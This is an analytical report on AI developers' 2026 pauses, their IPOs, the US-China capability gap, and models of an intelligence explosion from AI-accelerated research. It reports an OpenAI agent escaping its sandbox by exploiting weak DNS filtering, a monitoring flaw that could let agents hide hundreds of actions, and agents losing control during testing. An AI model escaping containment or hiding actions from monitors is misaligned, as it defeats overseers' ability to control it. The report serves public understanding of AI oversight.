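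The stock market adds to the pressure. Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in a funding round shortly before it began going public, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO*. Anthropic (2026) submitted its draft filing on June 1, and OpenAI followed on June 8 (PitchBook, 2026). Martin points out that both companies were preparing to go public at valuations above a trillion dollars, so the expected market reaction gave them a reason not to slow down, even if their leaders sincerely wanted to. AI stocks fell in the week after Amodei, Altman and others called for pacing.

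In September Altman said that safety concerns would delay OpenAI's share offering, so he did accept one financial cost. This is evidence that money does not decide everything, but postponing a share sale does not slow the development of AI models.

Outside shareholders could not simply vote to make Anthropic move faster. The company's founders will together hold 50.1% of the votes on most matters, according to its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). A trust whose members have no financial stake can elect a majority of the board. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, which must by law balance profit against a stated public purpose. These arrangements protect managers from being fired for slowing down, but the company would still have to pay for the computing it has already promised to buy.

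Anthropic's strategy also leaves little room for restraint. In Mowshowitz's reading of the original October filing, the company's core business plan is recursive self-improvement, and it expects to lose to its rivals without it. He also concludes that Anthropic will accept embedded evaluators (outside assessors with continuing, employee-like access) whether or not its rivals do, but will pace development only if the rest of the industry does.

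### OpenAI's September pause

OpenAI's second pause followed a new escape on September 20, when an agent working on an information-retrieval task got out of its sandbox. The agent exploited weak filtering of DNS, the system that translates website names into numerical addresses, to reach a public chatbot on the internet. OpenAI reported that its monitoring raised an alarm within 15 minutes and that human reviewers received it within another three. Early coverage linked the pause to the behavior of OpenAI's agents on government websites, which the company had disclosed a few hours before announcing the pause, but those incidents dated from the summer.

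OpenAI stopped training its latest models, evaluating them, and running them with software tools. ChatGPT and the company's services for outside developers continued as normal. The halt lasted 11 days and ended on October 1, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026). The public learned of the halt on September 25, five days after it began, and didn't learn that it had ended until October 23.

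OpenAI said it would resume training only when "confident that we have additional safeguards" (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). In practice, this meant a more secure sandbox. The company barred internet access during frontier training and had teams of AI agents try to break out. According to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), the agents found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI fixed before resuming training. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* specifies that OpenAI restarted reinforcement learning and internal use of its top models.

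That was a sensible test of containment, but the agent's behavior was a separate problem. It escaped even though its training had penalized this kind of escape. OpenAI decided to abandon that training run and start a new one with more alignment measures, but it did not have to show anyone that those measures worked before it resumed. Earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research had found several flaws in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes when they published their findings in October.

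Altman and Brockman wrote on November 30, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, that the pause had come "at a real competitive cost to OpenAI" (quoted in The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point*, 2026). They gave no figure, but by the arithmetic above, an 11-day delay to all growth would cost a company growing as fast as Anthropic a little under 5% of later revenue. The cost to OpenAI was probably lower, because its products stayed on sale.

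The essay mainly proposes that all frontier developers agree on limits to how far AI may surpass people, and put safeguards in place before each step up. Altman and Brockman would rather never build superintelligence than lose human control by building it, and they call this "a commitment every frontier lab should be willing to make", according to *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026). The essay names no outside body to verify compliance. It does show why a company might publicize what it gave up by pausing, since having just made that sacrifice strengthens its case for asking rivals to make sacrifices too.

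Pausing also has commercial benefits. Altman argued in September that shifting toward safety would be worth the cost because it would maintain confidence in American AI companies, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for 'Pacing' AI Development* (2026). Losing that confidence can be expensive. On November 16, California's attorney general sued OpenAI, alleging that it had lost control of autonomous agents at least 80 times during testing.

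### Anthropic crosses its own threshold

On November 10, Anthropic disclosed in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. A day earlier, it had published its assessment that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold. The two statements are compatible because the policy allows two ways to meet the threshold.

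Anthropic can meet the threshold in two ways. The first is to have a single model that could replace all of its research staff at a competitive cost, and Anthropic does not think Mythos 5.2 is close to this. The second, as Zinner explains, is for Anthropic to observe or expect two years' worth of baseline progress at the company in a single year. AI must plausibly account for a substantial part of that doubling, and the trend must seem likely to bring even greater acceleration.

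Once the threshold is reached, Anthropic plans to record its critical AI development work and have AI search the records for security threats and for suspicious behavior by people or models. It calls this "eyes on everything". It also plans ambitious security research, systematic alignment assessments and risk reports open to outside review. None of these plans requires Anthropic to stop, whereas its policy before February would have required it to pause training if it did not have the required security in place.

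Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. The filing does not date the expected doubling, estimate its size or list the models involved. In it, Anthropic wrote that it was still "evaluating the implications" and warned investors that it might lose sight of parts of its own research as AI took on more of the work. Five days before the determination, ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) had reported METR's finding that the company was developing AI twice as fast as a year earlier.

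On November 18 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit research and advocacy group, published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". It mainly accused Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The statement's organizers also cited the February withdrawal. The Next Web reported that the signers included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark. Some signers were safety researchers and others were accelerationists, who want AI to advance faster. The organizers counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

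Some of Anthropic's own researchers had made related criticisms. Jacob Coxon, who announced in September that he was leaving, wrote of Anthropic and OpenAI that "Neither company is acting responsibly". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, supported him in a post quoted by Axios. Hubinger believed the company was trying its best, but said it had no plan to solve alignment for superintelligence and was not clearly on track to have one. The two disagree about whether Anthropic is acting in good faith, but not about how prepared it is. The statement is harder to defend if it means that Anthropic is less safe than its rivals, because OpenAI and Google DeepMind also have escape clauses and Coxon criticized OpenAI just as strongly.

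### Competition or bad drafting?

The other explanation for the broken promises is that companies wrote thresholds they could not measure. Anthropic's acceleration threshold, for example, uses as its baseline the progress the company would have made without significant help from AI, which nobody can observe once AI helps with nearly everything. METR calculated from figures in Anthropic's private August report that the acceleration had reached a factor of 1.97, just below the threshold of 2. The difference is 11 days of baseline progress over a year, far less than anybody can measure. METR thought Anthropic might already have crossed the threshold by July 15, though most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned toward thinking it had not.

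Anthropic also warned in October that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterward, and a week later it added that this had already happened. Such a delay would make a company late to stop, even if it intended to keep its promise.

The stops of 2026 help to separate the two explanations:

| Case | Trigger | What the developer stopped | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer | Attack on Hugging Face | Reinforcement learning on its latest models | Two weeks |
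| Anthropic, summer | Three incidents of its own | Higher-risk reinforcement learning environments | Several weeks |
| OpenAI, September | Escape through DNS | Training, evaluation and tool use of its latest models | 11 days |
| Anthropic, November | Declared acceleration threshold | Nothing under its policy | None |

Developers stopped when the trigger was an obvious event and the repair would take weeks. Competition did not prevent those pauses, which gives some support to the drafting explanation. The acceleration threshold was much vaguer, and pausing to honor it would have meant halting the work Anthropic's business depends on until the danger passed.

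But bad drafting cannot explain what Anthropic changed in February. It could have sharpened its vague thresholds and kept the commitment to pause. Instead it removed the commitment, and its main argument was about what rivals would do. OpenAI and Google DeepMind also made exceptions for rivals' conduct, which do not depend on how well anyone can measure a model. Competition therefore probably explains most of the retreat, while vague thresholds made it easier to carry out and harder for outsiders to dispute. With a sharper definition of "twice as fast", Anthropic might have known months earlier that it had crossed the line, but its current policy would still have allowed it to continue.

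## How much does rivalry between the United States and China limit a slowdown?

Bessent cited China as his reason for not pausing. But the leading country can slow down for some time before its rival catches up. How long depends on its lead, which is the time the follower would need, at its own speed, to reach the leader's present capability.

### The gap between the models

Most estimates put the best Chinese models four to nine months behind the best American ones. CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing center, found that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind, because it performed about as well as GPT-5, which had come out eight months earlier. CAISI used a statistical model that gives each AI system a capability score and each question a difficulty, then uses the difference to calculate the chance of a correct answer. DeepSeek's own selection of tests had suggested a gap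 of only two months, but CAISI chose its tests before seeing the results and included some that are not public. Epoch AI, a research group that uses a similar method, found an average gap of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14.

In July 2026 the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which beat leading American models on some coding tests. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous blogger scaling01 (2026) found that K3 was less than two months behind the American frontier on an index weighted toward coding and agent tasks, but 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on Epoch AI's broader index. The headline of Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) therefore went too far.

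K3 was also much weaker than the best American models at cyberattacks, the ability that caused the most alarm in 2026. In a simulated attack on a corporate network, K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, while the best American models completed 28.5, according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

Some reports give the gap as a percentage, such as the 2.7% in The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026). That is a difference in test scores, and converting it into months requires knowing how fast the scores are rising.

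The estimates in months measure how long ago an American model was as good as the best Chinese model is now. The relevant figure for a slowdown is how long Chinese developers will take to reach the current American level, which may be longer. scaling01 projected that in March 2027 Chinese models would match Mythos Preview, a restricted model that Anthropic announced in April 2026. That is a gap of 11 months, or about nine if Moonshot and its rival Z.AI stay on their own steeper trends. The margins of error run from roughly seven to 14 months, and American developers may have stronger models that they have not announced. Eight months is a reasonable, slightly cautious working figure.

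### The gap in computing

China is much further behind in computing capacity. One of its largest AI data centers, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee (Cottier and Bye, 2026, *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*).

Cottier and Bye, who work with Epoch AI, used satellite images to identify the cooling units on the buildings. They estimated how much heat those units could remove, and from that how much power the computers inside could use. They then used estimates of Huawei's chip sales to infer which chips were probably installed. They concluded that the site was running about 113,000 Huawei chips, equivalent to 81,000 of Nvidia's H100, the usual unit of comparison. The H100 equivalent could plausibly be anywhere from 36,000 to 141,000, or about 3% to 12% of Colossus 2.

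A country's largest computing site matters most for training one very large model, while its total computing capacity matters more for running many agents and experiments at once. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates from customs and production data that 72% of the AI computing capacity added since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. The gap looks smaller when measured by electricity, since *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) counts more than 24 gigawatts of data centers in China and 56 in the United States. But that count covers data centers of all kinds, and Huawei's chips do less computing per watt than Nvidia's.

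Chinese developers also use foreign-made chips. They rent Nvidia chips in other countries, so a count of computers inside China understates the computing power they use. Epoch AI estimates that smuggled chips made up about a third of China's computing capacity at the end of 2025. Huawei cannot easily replace these chips, since it will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026.

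Chinese models are only months behind American ones, even though the United States has about seven times as much computing power. This suggests that repeating an advance takes far less computing than making it first.

### What a lead can buy

In Amodei's plan, companies in democratic countries would limit their pace together, and seeking agreement with authoritarian governments would be a separate step. Without that agreement, the democracies can slow down only by the amount of their lead.

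Suppose the leader is L months ahead and slows to a fraction s of the follower's speed. Each month the follower gains 1 − s months' worth of progress on the leader, so it catches up after L/(1 − s) months. If L is 8 and s is 0.5, that takes 16 months. The leader makes eight months' worth of progress in that time, so the slowdown delays it by eight months.

The delay is the same at any speed. Over L/(1 − s) months the leader makes sL/(1 − s) months' worth of progress. The difference is L(1 − s)/(1 − s), which is simply L:

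| Leader's speed, as a fraction of the follower's | Months until caught | Months' worth of progress | Delay gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (full stop) | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| 0.5 | 16 | 8 | 8 |
| 0.75 | 32 | 24 | 8 |
| 0.9 | 80 | 72 | 8 |

How sharply the leader slows down still matters for safety research. A full stop gives researchers eight months to study today's models, while a gentler slowdown spreads the delay over years and lets them study more capable ones. Either way, any months of its lead that the leader uses now will not be available later, when models are more dangerous.

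Amodei hopes to gain "even an extra year or two", which is longer than the United States' eight-month lead. A government that insisted on staying three months ahead would gain only five months. The pauses so far have used very little of the lead. OpenAI's 11-day halt in September used less than 5% of it. If being caught is unacceptable, Bessent is right that the United States cannot pause indefinitely while China races, but it could pause for months. An individual American company has much less room to pause, because its closest rivals are other American companies.

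Because this calculation measures delay against the follower's speed, a leader that normally moves faster can slow to that speed and keep its lead indefinitely. According to scaling01's trend lines, Anthropic's score on Epoch AI's index was rising by 25 points a year, Z.AI's by 16 and Moonshot's by 14. If those rates continued, Anthropic could slow down by about a third without Z.AI narrowing the gap. This is the best support for Amodei's claim that the United States need not lose its lead under coordinated pacing. But the trends are based on few models, and OpenAI's score was rising by only 14 points a year, more slowly than Z.AI's.

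### When the follower copies the leader

Chinese developers learn a good deal from American models, so their speed depends partly on American progress, which the discussion so far has left out. One way they learn is distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a more capable one. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation, describes researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University who used about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 to help train an Alibaba model. The researchers warned that relying too heavily on distillation could leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs.

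A follower that copies the leader slows down when the leader does. Suppose half of the follower's progress comes from copying, and that half slows in proportion to the leader. When the leader drops to half speed, the follower drops to three-quarters. If the leader started eight months ahead, the follower needs 32 months to catch up instead of 16, and the delay gained doubles from 8 months to 16. In general, if the leader starts L months ahead and a share c of the follower's progress comes from copying, the delay is L/(1 − c) months.

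In *America First*, the blogger mtslive speculates that an agreement among American companies might therefore slow the whole frontier while preserving their lead. But nobody has measured c. A US official told Reuters that industrial-scale distillation was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations said it was one of several factors. The slowdown might also come later than the formula implies. A follower eight months behind would still have eight months of existing American advances to copy, so it might hardly slow down until it had nearly caught up. Its reliance on copying would limit it only then, because copying cannot take it past the leader.

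### Chips, safeguards and theft

The United States can also lengthen L by slowing China. On November 19, 2026, a new US rule began restricting Chinese companies' access to large amounts of advanced American computing power in overseas data centers by requiring licenses. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses that access entirely, according to people quoted in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). One of them said that American companies' safeguards against distillation had already helped delay Z.AI's next flagship model.

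If doubling the time between releases halved the speed of progress, an eight-month lead would become 16 months. That is probably too generous, since developers can make each release a bigger step. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) gives a more modest figure of up to nine months in its headline. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now or never moment*, Anthropic has sketched a scenario in which Washington closes the loopholes in chip exports, cloud access and distillation, and the United States ends up 12 to 24 months ahead. That would provide the "year or two" Amodei wants, but Anthropic competes with the Chinese companies these measures would hold back.

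The United States could also shorten its lead by selling chips to China. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that exporting three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce domestically until at least 2028. Theft would shorten the lead faster, because a rival that stole a model's weights would match that model as soon as it had the chips to run it. A country that slowed down without improving its security could therefore lose its whole lead in one theft.

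### What is China racing for?

A slowdown is less risky for the United States if China's government is not trying to reach AGI first. Most of the public evidence suggests that it cares more about putting AI to use than about getting there first. The State Council's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 set adoption targets for AI devices and agents of more than 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. Stimson Center's *America is Running the Wrong AI Race* describes a government that treats AI as infrastructure and has rapidly introduced it in factories, ports, power grids and hospitals. Beijing's encouragement of distillation also fits this pattern, because the documents AsiaOne describes promote it as a way to make AI cheaper and easier to use in manufacturing, and do not instruct companies to copy American models.

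The evidence on whether China is seeking AGI is not conclusive. In April 2023 the Politburo called for attention to AI using a Chinese term that can mean either AGI or general-purpose AI. China's shortage of chips also makes its behavior hard to interpret, because a government that wanted AGI but could not build the largest data centers might well concentrate on applications in the meantime. China's priorities could change if it got more chips, or if American progress alarmed its leaders.

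The Chinese government's aims also don't determine what Chinese companies will do. Moonshot's K3 came within about five months of the American frontier, whether or not the government was aiming for AGI. An American slowdown would therefore still let China catch up. But a government that mainly wants productive factories has less reason to rush ahead once its companies have caught up, and less to lose by agreeing to a limit on the most powerful systems.

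### Is the lead worth holding?

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the most influential case for keeping the American lead in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. He argued that superintelligence would give whoever had it a decisive military advantage, and that a comfortable lead would let the United States slow down for safety at the most dangerous moment. In 2025, Dario Amodei and Matt Pottinger, a former deputy national security adviser, likewise urged the incoming Trump administration to establish a lasting advantage. In a paper on 2028, Anthropic argues that democracies must lead so that they, rather than authoritarian governments, shape the rules for AI.

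Others want to win without necessarily slowing down. David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, helped lead work on the administration's 2025 AI plan, titled *Winning the Race*. The consulting firm American Global Strategies (2026) argues that heavy-handed attempts to slow China or preserve the American lead are likely to backfire, and that the United States will win by innovating and spreading its technology abroad.

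The best reply to both groups is that a lead makes nobody safer unless the leader uses it to improve safety. Aschenbrenner's argument depends on the United States slowing down when it matters, and a government that sees any slowdown as losing will not slow down. Amodei's position shows how much the decision to slow down depends on evidence. In an earlier interview with ChinaTalk, he called the argument that China would jump ahead if America slowed down "absolutely correct", but said very strong evidence of danger might change both countries' incentives. By September 2026 he thought the danger justified slowing down.

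Critics of racing argue that it is self-defeating. Max Tegmark, who leads the Future of Life Institute, calls the contest a suicide race. He argues that nobody knows how to control a superintelligence, so the country that builds one first will lose control of it and gain nothing. *The Manhattan Trap* describes two further dangers that remain even if control is possible. A rival that expects to be overpowered may attack before the leader finishes, and a government that wins may hold enough power to threaten its own country's democracy.

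If one government stops alone, a less worried rival can still build the same system later, which is the best reply to Tegmark's argument. In the RAND model described earlier, the better choice depends on how great the danger is, so Tegmark's argument is strongest if both governments accept it. Until then, a lead gives the more worried government time to collect evidence and persuade the other.

Lengthening the American lead may make it harder to persuade China to cooperate. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* argues that the aggressive American approach risks conflict and undermines progress toward a global framework for AI safety. Chip controls could give the United States several more months, but after that it would need China's cooperation to continue the slowdown.

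## Could AI that improves AI set off an intelligence explosion?

The calculations about leads assume that AI improves at a steady pace. That assumption fails if AI systems take over AI research, because each improvement could then speed up the next. An intelligence explosion is a period in which this feedback makes progress accelerate sharply. A developer a few months ahead could end up years ahead, and the model a safety team was studying could become obsolete before the team finished. Whether the feedback is strong enough depends on how quickly discoveries get harder and how much computing power they require.

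### Good's argument

The British mathematician I. J. Good made the original argument in 1965, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so it could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design better ones still, and Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion that left human intelligence far behind. He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

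The step from intelligence to better design follows from the definition, but an explosion needs two more assumptions. One is that the improvements do not dwindle. Suppose a machine designs a successor 10% better than itself, the successor designs one 5% better, and each later gain is half the one before. The machines would never get more than about 21% better than the first. The other assumption is that design takes only thinking. AI researchers test their ideas by training trial models, which takes chips, electricity and time that intelligence alone cannot supply.

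Good's argument assumed AI that surpasses people at everything, but it would only need to surpass them at AI research. It could also speed up that research well before it could do all of it.

### A model of the feedback loop

Economists have a standard equation for discoveries that get harder as they accumulate, and *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses a version of it. In its simplest form:

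growth rate of A = constant × R^λ × A^(−β)

A is the quality of AI software, meaning how much useful work it gets out of a given computer, and R is research effort. The exponent λ accounts for researchers duplicating each other's work. If λ is 0.6, doubling the research effort makes progress only 1.52 times as fast. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.5, the same research effort improves software only 71% as fast once the software is twice as good.

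If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computers, software that is twice as good does twice as much research, so R rises in proportion to A. The growth rate is then proportional to A^(λ−β), and whether it rises or falls depends on r, which is λ divided by β. Progress accelerates if r is above 1, because the extra research more than makes up for ideas getting harder to find, and slows down if r is below 1.

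| | λ = 0.6, β = 0.5 | λ = 0.4, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| r | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| Extra research after A doubles multiplies speed by | 1.52 | 1.32 |
| Harder ideas divide speed by | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| Length of each doubling, relative to the last | 0.93 | 1.07 |
| Time for ten doublings, if the first takes a year | 7.5 years | 13.9 years |
| Length of the eleventh doubling | 6 months | 2 years |

If the acceleration never slowed, all the remaining doublings would fit within 15 years of the start and A would become infinite. That is physically impossible, so a real explosion would level off at some point, which the equation doesn't show, as researchers used up the available gains and r fell below 1.

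Progress could speed up even if r is below 1, because handing research over to AI could bring a large one-time increase in effort before any feedback begins. If effort rose tenfold in the slowing case, progress would immediately become 2.5 times as fast. It would then slow with each doubling, but would stay above its original pace until software had improved 10,000-fold.

### How large is r?

Researchers estimate r from past growth rates. When software efficiency and research effort both grow steadily, the benefit of more effort must exactly offset the growing difficulty of further improvement, and r equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, puts efficiency growth at about 2.5-fold a year and the growth of research staff at leading developers at about 2.4-fold. The ratio of the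 logarithms of these figures gives an r of 1.07.

Tadepalli, an economist at the research institute GovAI, also collects estimates from Erdil and colleagues (2024), Davidson and Houlden (2025), Ho and Whitfill (2025), and Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson (2025), who wrote for the research nonprofit Forethought:

| Estimate | Field | Central value of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
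| Tadepalli | Mainly language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Eth and Davidson | Several fields | None given | 1–4 |

Most of the central values are above 1, but most of the ranges extend both above and below it. All of them come from a time when people did nearly all the research.

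Tadepalli argues that a single r isn't enough. The standard equation implies that enough first-year computer science students could replace Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli finds that implausible and separates two kinds of progress. Efficiency is how much research a computer does on tasks that AI can already perform, while capability is the share of research tasks that AI can perform. If only efficiency improves, the tasks left to people limit overall progress. Capability gains alone spread the same computers over more tasks, without increasing the total amount of AI labor. An explosion therefore needs returns above 1 on both.

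Tadepalli estimates capability using METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. From the lengths of METR's test tasks, Tadepalli calculates that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work still left to people. This gives a return on capability of 3.45. The return on efficiency is 1.07, so efficiency is the more likely obstacle to an intelligence explosion. Both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of 200,000 simulations that varied the inputs within the published evidence.

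Tadepalli cautions that 49% is not the probability of an explosion. The figure mostly reflects ignorance about how fast efficiency is improving. An explosion occurred in none of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth and in 85% of those in the fastest fifth. Developers could narrow this uncertainty considerably by publishing how quickly the cost of running their models at a fixed level of performance is falling.

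### Would a shortage of computing power stop it?

Estimates like these count researchers but leave out the computers they use to run experiments. Developers' computing power grew along with their staff, so if some of the past progress came from running more experiments, the estimates overstate the researchers' contribution. If AI were improving AI on fixed hardware, it could produce far more ideas than it could test.

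Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how serious this limit is by estimating the elasticity of substitution between research labor and computing power. If the elasticity is above 1, labor can stand in for computing power, for instance when researchers choose experiments more carefully or learn from smaller ones. If it is below 1, a shortage of either input limits how much the other can contribute.

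Whitfill and Wu examined OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, a total of 27 company-years. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages, and companies responded by using far more of it per employee. From this, they estimated an elasticity of 2.58, which means labor substitutes easily for computing power. But frontier models were also growing, so a realistic test of an idea took more and more computing power. When Whitfill and Wu counted near-frontier experiments instead of raw computing power, the elasticity was −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

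Neither number can settle the dispute. Whitfill and Wu did not know how much computing power each company used for research, so they assumed it was always a third of what the company used for training, a ratio taken from one news report about OpenAI in 2024. In the second calculation, this means assuming that the number of frontier experiments a company could run never changed, which they warn could make the result badly wrong.

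Whitfill and Wu's theory is more useful than their estimates. If the elasticity is above 1, an explosion still requires only that r exceed 1. If it is below 1, research effort hits a ceiling, and progress can accelerate indefinitely only if ideas get easier to find as software improves. They consider that implausible, because human researchers working alone would then set off an explosion too.

The ceiling could still be high. Suppose labor and computing power matter equally at the start, computing power stays fixed, and λ is 0.6. With an elasticity of 0.5, unlimited AI labor could at most double the research effort, which would make progress 1.5 times as fast. With an elasticity of 0.8, it could raise the effort up to 16-fold and make progress 5.3 times as fast. Neither is strictly an explosion, but any regulator would find it hard to keep up with a fivefold speed-up.

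At an elasticity of exactly 1, fixed hardware multiplies r by labor's share of research. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* puts that share at about 70%, based on figures for all American research and development. In the accelerating case above, this would cut r from 1.2 to 0.84, so progress would slow instead of accelerating. Tadepalli's model leaves out computing power for experiments, so its results may be biased toward an explosion.

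### What Anthropic reported in June

Developers can observe the feedback loop directly, and Anthropic published some of its internal data in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. The post came out on June 4, 2026, Scientific American reported, three days after the company submitted its draft filing to go public. Figures that show how capable Claude is also help to sell it. But Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, who wrote the post, are fairly open about the weaknesses of their evidence:

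| Measure | Earlier | Later | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code merged per engineer per day | 2024 level | 8 times as much in the second quarter of 2026 | Counts quantity, not quality |
| Speed-up Claude achieved in code that trains a small model | 3 times in May 2025 | 52 times in April 2026 | Depends on how slow the original code was |
| Success on the most open-ended coding tasks | About 26% in late 2025 | 76% in May 2026 | Another copy of Claude judged success |

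Claude is already far better than people at the narrow job of speeding up training code. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make the code four times as fast. Claude also wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged in May.

It is difficult to convert any of this into a rate of progress. In March, Anthropic polled 130 research staff, and the median respondent said they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower, since developers tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. Thomas Kwa, of METR, infers from the code figures that AI has plausibly made Anthropic's researchers more than twice as productive, because engineers could not have used so much extra code if the rest of their job were a strict bottleneck. Others at METR disagree, and the inference is weaker if much of the new code is less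 valuable than the old.

In the most striking result, a group of Claude agents carried out a complete research project for Anthropic on an open problem in AI safety, how a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers working for about a week had closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's potential. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of computing. They designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. Their method also did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

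### METR's measurement

Anthropic then let an outside group, METR, examine whether this help was making its models improve faster. METR published its findings in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff spent 11 weeks at the company. The team interviewed about 15 employees and studied data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

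METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR settled on "around twice" as fast but would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3.

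Including unreleased models rules out the reading that there was a single jump at Mythos, with no change in pace before or after it. The public models alone could be read that way, as Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Some specialists had expected a much smaller speed-up, including Greenblatt, who had forecast 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. If so, Anthropic would be moving at roughly 1.2 times its old pace without AI's help. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that most of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so the doubling may not extend to messier work.

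Readers cannot check the attribution to AI because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. The redactions include estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. METR was free to state its broad conclusions, but it says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that Anthropic's own researchers were also unsure about it. The 80% estimate is therefore an informed judgment that outsiders have to take largely on trust.

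Even if METR is right, a doubled pace does not show that r is above 1. Suppose Anthropic's staff were producing four times as much and nothing else changed. Progress would become 2.3 times as fast if λ were 0.6 and 1.7 times as fast if λ were 0.4. METR's confidence interval includes both figures. More research effort speeds up progress in both cases, but as ideas get harder to find, progress keeps accelerating in the first and fizzles out in the second.

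The weakness of the most alarming forecasts is that they depend on AI's acceleration of AI research compounding, and nobody has measured whether it does. Cotra, who did not work on METR's assessment, writes in the subtitle of *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that a "naive extrapolation" leads to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, gives a more careful reading by dividing the loop into three steps. Better models supply more research labor, more labor adds to total research effort, and more effort produces better models. Davidson now thinks the first step is much stronger than he had believed, because a modest rise in scores apparently produced a lot of extra labor. He changed his view of the second step only slightly. Anthropic doubled its pace without faster growth in training compute,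 which is evidence against the view that extra labor hardly helps, but doesn't test the more plausible view that computing power will cap the speed-up at several times today's pace. Some new algorithms may also work only at larger scales, so fixed hardware would keep researchers from finding them. Davidson concludes that an explosion has become more likely but that it "could still go either way".

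### Did reinforcement learning cause the jump?

In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous blogger offers a less dramatic explanation for Anthropic's faster progress. In the second half of 2024, the best scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index began rising about twice as fast. Almost all of that acceleration came from OpenAI, and Epoch AI notes that it roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which use reinforcement learning to work through problems at length. Anthropic's models began improving faster only about a year later, by a similar factor.
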